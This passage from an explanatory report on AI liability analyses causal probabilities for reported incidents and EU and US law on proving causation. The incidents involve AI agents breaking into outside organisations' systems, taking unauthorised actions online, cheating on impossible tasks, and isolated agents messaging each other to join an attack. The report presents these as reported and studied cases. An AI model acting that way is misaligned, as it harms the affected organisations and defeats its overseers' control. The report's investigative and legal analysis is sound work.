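Anthropic came closest to measuring the probability of sufficiency (PS) in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Eight ordinary models never attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in conditions that encourage cheating attacked in 38% of runs, so PS for that training is about 0.38, with an interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.52. However, the set-up was far from safe because the model could not complete the task honestly. In the simulated exercise with 150 runs, which was also faulty, PS for replacing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 was at least 0.74.

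Another useful re-run would give the same model a corrected prompt from the start. Anthropic reports only re-runs that added the correction partway through. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A correct prompt at the start might therefore lose its influence during a run of nearly 1,900 actions. It might also keep the model from starting on the harmful plan, but re-runs with later reminders can't measure that effect.

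Such experiments may also overestimate how often a model would do severe harm on real systems. In every simulated run where a model did severe harm, its reasoning correctly treated the surroundings, or the people in them, as fake. Investigators can't easily correct for this, because connecting a dangerous model to the real internet could harm more people.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so this kind of harm doesn't require an accidental connection. But we can't estimate PS from one incident without knowing how many runs were uneventful.

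### Which cause to name

People who agree on the facts have still named different causes. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew much of that defence, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs and that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on. Under both accounts, the incidents could not have happened without the open connection.

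The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the break-ins on the supply chain for tests, because one supplier built all the exercises. This makes the supplier's set-up a plausible necessary cause. To show that it was also close to sufficient, we would need to know how many of the supplier's exercises with an open connection ended without a break-in.

The OpenAI incident caused a similar dispute. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a summary of its first brief, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic security, but it considers how agents are trained a more serious concern. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*,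 Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats the breach mainly as a failure of the model and neglects corporate oversight and liability.

PN can't settle this dispute, because the attack probably needed both failures. The choice between them may matter little for OpenAI's liability, since the company both trained the agents and ran the test. It matters more in Anthropic's case, where another company built the exercises.

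### Who held the records

Almost all the evidence came from the companies under investigation. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic also missed one incident in its first search and found it only while collecting records for outside investigators.

OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research described the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI supplied all the material the researchers had, which was about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

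OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. METR says it covered 26 June to 13 July, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text indicates it. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running on one of the two models involved in the attack.

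OpenAI and the outside investigators at METR agree that the main model involved was an internal research prototype, which METR estimates accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. METR also found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the permitted way.

OpenAI could test this with existing records by comparing how often agents with possible tasks and agents with impossible tasks began to cheat. The comparison would be less useful for the attack itself, because once the agents were exchanging messages, one agent's impossible task could affect what another agent did.

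Anthropic has promised METR broader access to information about Anthropic's own incidents, including transcripts from outside the period when the incidents happened and interviews with staff who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

### What an incident database records

Once such cases become public, they may be added to a database such as the AI Incident Database, which is run by a non-profit. It defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". An event can therefore qualify without proof that an AI system caused it, and even if no harm occurred.

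The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses stronger causal language. Under its 2024 definition, an event is an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. If the harm is only plausible, the event is a hazard. The definition doesn't specify how probable the causal link must be or what to compare the system with. The OECD's public monitor uses software to collect and group news articles, so an entry is evidence of what the press reported.

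Editors of the AI Incident Database handle disputes mainly by recording them. They label the roles of developers, deployers and victims as alleged, attach several reports to one incident, and can add a response from the company involved. The entry on Florida teenager Sewell Setzer describes the chatbot's influence on him as alleged. This policy is sensible because the editors have no power to demand chat logs or question witnesses.

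The number of entries also depends on how editors group events. They could count Anthropic's disclosures as one incident, four incidents, or seven runs, and the software that Mythos 5 published reached 15 systems.

Stanford University's AI Index used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. More harm, more use of AI or more attention from journalists could explain the rise. The count isn't a minimum for harms that AI caused, because some of the allegations may be wrong. It also leaves out harms that nobody noticed or reported. For example, break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed until the company looked for them.

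The expected number of recorded harms that AI caused is the sum of their PNs. If 50 cases had a PN of 0.9 and another 50 had a PN of 0.2, the expected number caused by AI would be 55 out of 100. Neither database gives a PN for its entries.

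## The European Union's presumption of causation

A court has to rule for one side even when nobody can estimate the probability of necessity (PN) precisely. The claimant normally has to prove causation, so the company has the advantage when the cause is in doubt. The European Union (EU) changed this for some claims about unsafe products with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a court must sometimes presume that a defect caused the harm, and the company then loses unless it can show otherwise.

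The directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. The new rules cover only products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026.

### What the claimant has to prove

The directive replaces one from 1985. Under both, a company can be liable without having been careless. Article 10 of the new directive requires the claimant to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

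A "product" now includes software. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which tracks the new national laws, the law firm Wolf Theiss interprets this to include AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a business. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It is not defective merely because a better product exists, so a family could not win just by showing that a newer chatbot gives safer answers.

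The rule also narrows the choice of comparison system, because the causal link must be between the defect and the harm. If the dosing assistant is defective because it doesn't check its answers against the medicine's label, the natural comparison is an assistant that does, rather than no assistant.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless they use it only for work, and damage to data that they don't use for work at all. An injured factory worker could therefore claim. The retailer whose agent paid a wrongful refund would have to rely on other laws, as would Alice, whose bank refused her a loan, and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into.

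### Seeing the company's evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who has shown that her claim is plausible can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith, another law firm, says in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that this may mean compiling and sorting material rather than just handing over documents. An AI company might have to produce the claimant's chat log and its own safety tests of the version she used. The company can also ask for evidence from her, such as medical records.

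Disclosure covers only evidence that the company has. If it never recorded which version of a model answered the claimant, it has no such record to withhold. A company that keeps good records and refuses to disclose them may therefore be worse off than one that keeps none.

### When a court presumes the answer

Article 10 contains several presumptions:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
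|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

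The company can rebut any of these presumptions. If it refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes only that the product was defective, so the claimant still needs one of the presumptions in the last two rows to establish causation.

European judges were already using similar reasoning. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes two rulings by the EU's highest court. In 2015 the court held that a pacemaker could count as defective because devices of its type failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, it allowed national courts to rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions about defect and causation despite the lack of scientific consensus, but not to treat causation as automatically proved whenever certain facts were present. The new directive goes further and requires courts to presume the causal link once the conditions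 are met.

### A claimant with a PN between 0.3 and 0.8

Suppose a woman asks a newly released AI dosing assistant how much medicine to take, then overdoses and spends a week in hospital. Her expert compares the assistant with a version that checks its answers against the medicine's label, and estimates that PN is between 0.3 and 0.8.

She first tries to prove causation in the ordinary way. She fails because a more-likely-than-not standard would require the whole range to lie above one half, and it does not.

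She then asks for the company's records. They show that the assistant told her to take ten times the proper dose, but not whether she followed its answer or misread the bottle, so the range stays the same. The court finds that an assistant that makes such errors is defective. If the company had refused to hand over the records, the court would have presumed that the assistant was defective.

An overdose is typical of the damage that a tenfold error causes, so the court must now presume the causal link. The company loses unless it rebuts this presumption by showing that PN is below one half. It could do so with a log entry proving that she opened the answer only after taking the tablets.

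The presumption leaves PN unchanged and affects only cases in which the range includes one half:

| Range for PN | Claimant must prove causation | Company must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | company wins | company wins |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | company wins | claimant wins |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | claimant wins | claimant wins |

The company can seldom defend itself with data on other users, because a trial of a rare harm usually leaves the upper bound on PN at 1 unless the court accepts that the assistant never prevents an overdose.

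The suicide cases are harder to fit into this scheme. A company would dispute that suicide is "typically consistent" with a defect in a chatbot, so a family might need the last presumption in Article 10. The family would have to show that proof was excessively difficult, "in particular" because of technical or scientific complexity. Much of their difficulty is in showing what a person would have decided, but the words "in particular" allow for difficulties that are not technical or scientific.

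They would also have to show that a causal link was "likely", which the directive does not define. If it means a probability above one half, the presumption adds almost nothing in Ireland, where that is already the ordinary standard, but could add a great deal in Germany, where a judge normally has to be much more certain. A family with a probability range of 0.3 to 0.8 would still fail if "likely" meant above one half, but could succeed if a serious possibility were enough.

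National laws may widen these differences. According to Wolf Theiss, Austria's draft requires the causal link to be likely, while Bulgaria's requires only facts that support "a plausible inference". Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties". Member states cannot adopt stricter or more lenient rules than the directive's unless it allows them to, so courts may have to decide whether such wording is valid.

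A company found liable normally owes the victim's whole loss. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the company owes the victim, although the victim's own fault can. In the Florida crash, Tesla had to compensate Dillon Angulo for only 33% of his losses. Under the EU rule, it would have owed him the full $70 million and could have tried to recover part of that from the driver.

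### Countries and harms outside the new rules

By late November, Hungary, Croatia and Slovakia had adopted their laws, while Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not, according to Wolf Theiss. When Reed Smith surveyed all 27 states earlier, in August, Lithuania had adopted its law, Germany and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain showed no sign of progress.

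A missed deadline hurts claimants because individuals generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A Polish court, for example, would have to apply existing Polish law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible.

The starting date is also hard to apply to AI. A product comes onto the market when a company first makes it available in the EU, but a chatbot that has been available for years may run on a model released last week. Claims about older products remain under the 1985 rules, so courts will have to decide when a new model makes a chatbot a new product.

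In 2022 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the other harms. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims against companies that use AI systems but don't make them. It would have let a court presume that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. In a suicide case, the presumption would have helped the claimant link the company's conduct to the chatbot's reply, but not prove that the person would otherwise have lived.

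The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The break-ins by AI agents have since revived the idea. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that usually support the Commission's president disagree about bringing the rules back. A Green member replied to worries about innovation by saying that we never call a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house.

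### Records that companies need not yet keep

A right to see evidence is useful only if someone has to create that evidence. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains three duties that could help, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and some systems in regulated products such as medical devices. When it drafted the law, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Commission places chatbots and AI companions in a separate category, whose providers mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

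The three duties provide different information to different people:

| Duty | Formal starting date | Who gets the information | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | The person affected by a decision | What would have happened without the system |
| Incident report (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 | The authorities | Any right for the victim to see the report |
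| Logging (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | The companies that make or use the system | Most of what an exact replay needs |

*Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission, gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements from the company that used the system. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a system listed in Annex III and significantly affects the person. If Alice's bank had used AI to judge her credit, she could ask what part it played, but the bank would not have to calculate whether she would have got the loan as a man. BEUC, a European consumer group, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. That would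 often require some information about what would have changed the result.

Article 73 requires companies to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link with the AI system or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, suspicion is enough and the limit is 10 days, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. A PN between 0.3 and 0.8 would surely count as a reasonable likelihood, so the same evidence could trigger a report and still be too weak to win compensation under the ordinary rules. A claimant could ask a court to order disclosure of the report, but the report is not an admission that the system caused the harm.

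Article 73 also protects some evidence. While investigating, a company must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The rule does not prevent the change after that, so a careful claimant would ask a court early on to order the company to preserve the original version.

Logs would matter most for replaying what an AI system did. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can spot risks and monitor how the systems work. It specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The article doesn't mention random draws or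 the model's probabilities, which an investigator may need to re-run an agent with the same chance outcomes. Article 19 of the Act requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The Product Liability Directive gives claimants three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so a company could lawfully delete the logs before a claim arrived.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's logging duty, partly because technical standards were late. For almost a year, claimants can therefore demand records that the AI Act does not yet require companies to create about Annex III systems. For regulated products, this period lasts about 20 months.

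The delay probably weakens the other two duties too. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, confirms that they have formally applied since August. But the regulation also postponed Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, so nobody has to explain or report anything yet. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a hiring tool released in November 2027 might never need to keep a log. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

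Other reporting duties apply to the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but the scope of those duties is also uncertain. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that the law may not cover similar incidents in future.

### Three rules applied to 100 claimants

With better records, an expert might be able to reduce the range for PN to a single figure. The court would still need a rule for turning that figure into a payment. Suppose 100 people have each lost €10,000 after using the same product, and nothing distinguishes their cases. If PN is 0.4, the product caused about 40 of the losses, but nobody can tell which:

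| Rule | PN is 0.4 | PN is 0.6 | PN is between 0.3 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant must show that causation is more likely than not | pays nobody, though the product harmed 40 | pays all 100, 40 of them wrongly | pays nobody, though the product harmed 30 to 80 |
| Company must show that it is not | pays nobody, though the product harmed 40 | pays all 100, 40 of them wrongly | pays all 100, 20 to 70 of them wrongly |
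| Payment in proportion to PN | pays each person €4,000 | pays each person €6,000 | pays each person between €3,000 and €8,000 |

The more-likely-than-not rule produces the smallest total error in payments, counting both underpayments and overpayments. At a PN of 0.4, it denies €10,000 to each of the 40 people whom the product harmed, an error of €400,000. Proportional payment underpays those 40 people by €6,000 each and gives €4,000 each to the 60 people whom the product did not harm, an error of €480,000. Both totals are the same at a PN of 0.6 as at 0.4. For each euro of loss, the error is the smaller of PN and 1 − PN under the first rule and 2 × PN × (1 − PN) under proportional payment, which is larger unless PN is 0, 0.5 or 1.

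Under proportional payment, the company pays a total of €400,000 at a PN of 0.4 or €600,000 at 0.6, which equals the losses its product caused these people. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, it would pay nothing at 0.4 and €1 million at 0.6. That rule weakens deterrence, because a company whose product always has a PN of 0.4 could go on harming 40 in every 100 claimants without paying anything. A company with a PN of 0.6 would also have a strong reason to fund studies that might bring the estimate just below one half.

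The Dutch Supreme Court accepted proportional liability in *Nefalit v. Karamus* (2006). A worker who had smoked and been exposed to asbestos developed lung cancer, and an expert put the probability that asbestos had caused it at 55%. The employer had to pay 55% of the loss.

One objection is that proportional payment gives nobody the right amount, since each person's loss was either due to the product or not. It would also encourage claims from people with a PN of 0.05, whose legal costs could exceed their payment. It requires a single PN, so a range of 0.3 to 0.8 would leave the two sides arguing over €5,000 per person. The Product Liability Directive does not provide for proportional payment, and national courts may not be free to add it to claims under the directive.

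When everyone knows PN, a presumption gives the same result as the ordinary rule if the company can rebut the presumption by showing that PN is below one half. In a country such as Germany, where the company may have to prove to a much higher standard that its system did not cause the harm, a PN of 0.4 might not be low enough. The company would then pay all 100 people, including the 60 whose harm it did not cause.

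### Who should lose when the evidence is unclear

The main argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the company can produce evidence about causation and an injured user cannot. Only the company has the logs and can restore the model and run a randomised test. If the user must prove causation, the company benefits from keeping few records and never measuring its product's effects. If the company must disprove causation, it may have to pay damages because it lacks that evidence, so a company that expected many claims might pay for the large tests needed to narrow the estimate of PN.

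Companies can reply that they often could not rebut the presumption even if they had behaved well and kept every record. No log shows whether a person would have died anyway, and a trial would rarely settle it. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have talked to many people who later come to harm for other reasons. Paying all of them would turn its maker into a general insurer. Small companies might be unable to buy insurance, and some might withdraw products that prevent more harm than they cause.

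Claimants have a good answer to part of this. The presumption applies only if a court first finds or presumes a defect and finds that the harm is typical of it, or else finds that proof is excessively difficult and causation is likely. A company can also argue that its product meets the required level of safety, which it should have tested.

The objection is stronger when the court presumes both the defect and the causal link, as Article 10 allows. The company may then have to pay even though nobody has proved that its product was unsafe or caused the harm. If the court accepted a low probability as "likely" for both, the rule would come close to the insurance scheme that companies fear.

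### The burden of proof in the United States

In the United States, the plaintiff usually has to prove causation, but courts have occasionally made exceptions. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so PN was one half for each hunter, and neither was more likely than not to have caused the injury. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet. Neither could, so both were liable.

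In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court came close to proportional payment. A woman blamed her tumour on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy but could not identify the company that made it. The court allowed her to recover damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

Neither exception would help much in a typical chatbot case. The hunter's injury certainly came from one of the two guns, and the woman still had to prove that the drug had caused her tumour. A bereaved family usually knows which chatbot the person used but not whether the person would have died without it.

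US lawmakers proposed a series of AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn of 2026, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*. A new safety duty can make it easier to show that a company did something wrong, but it doesn't shift the burden of proving causation unless the law expressly says so. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products, as the EU now does, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that the product caused their harm.
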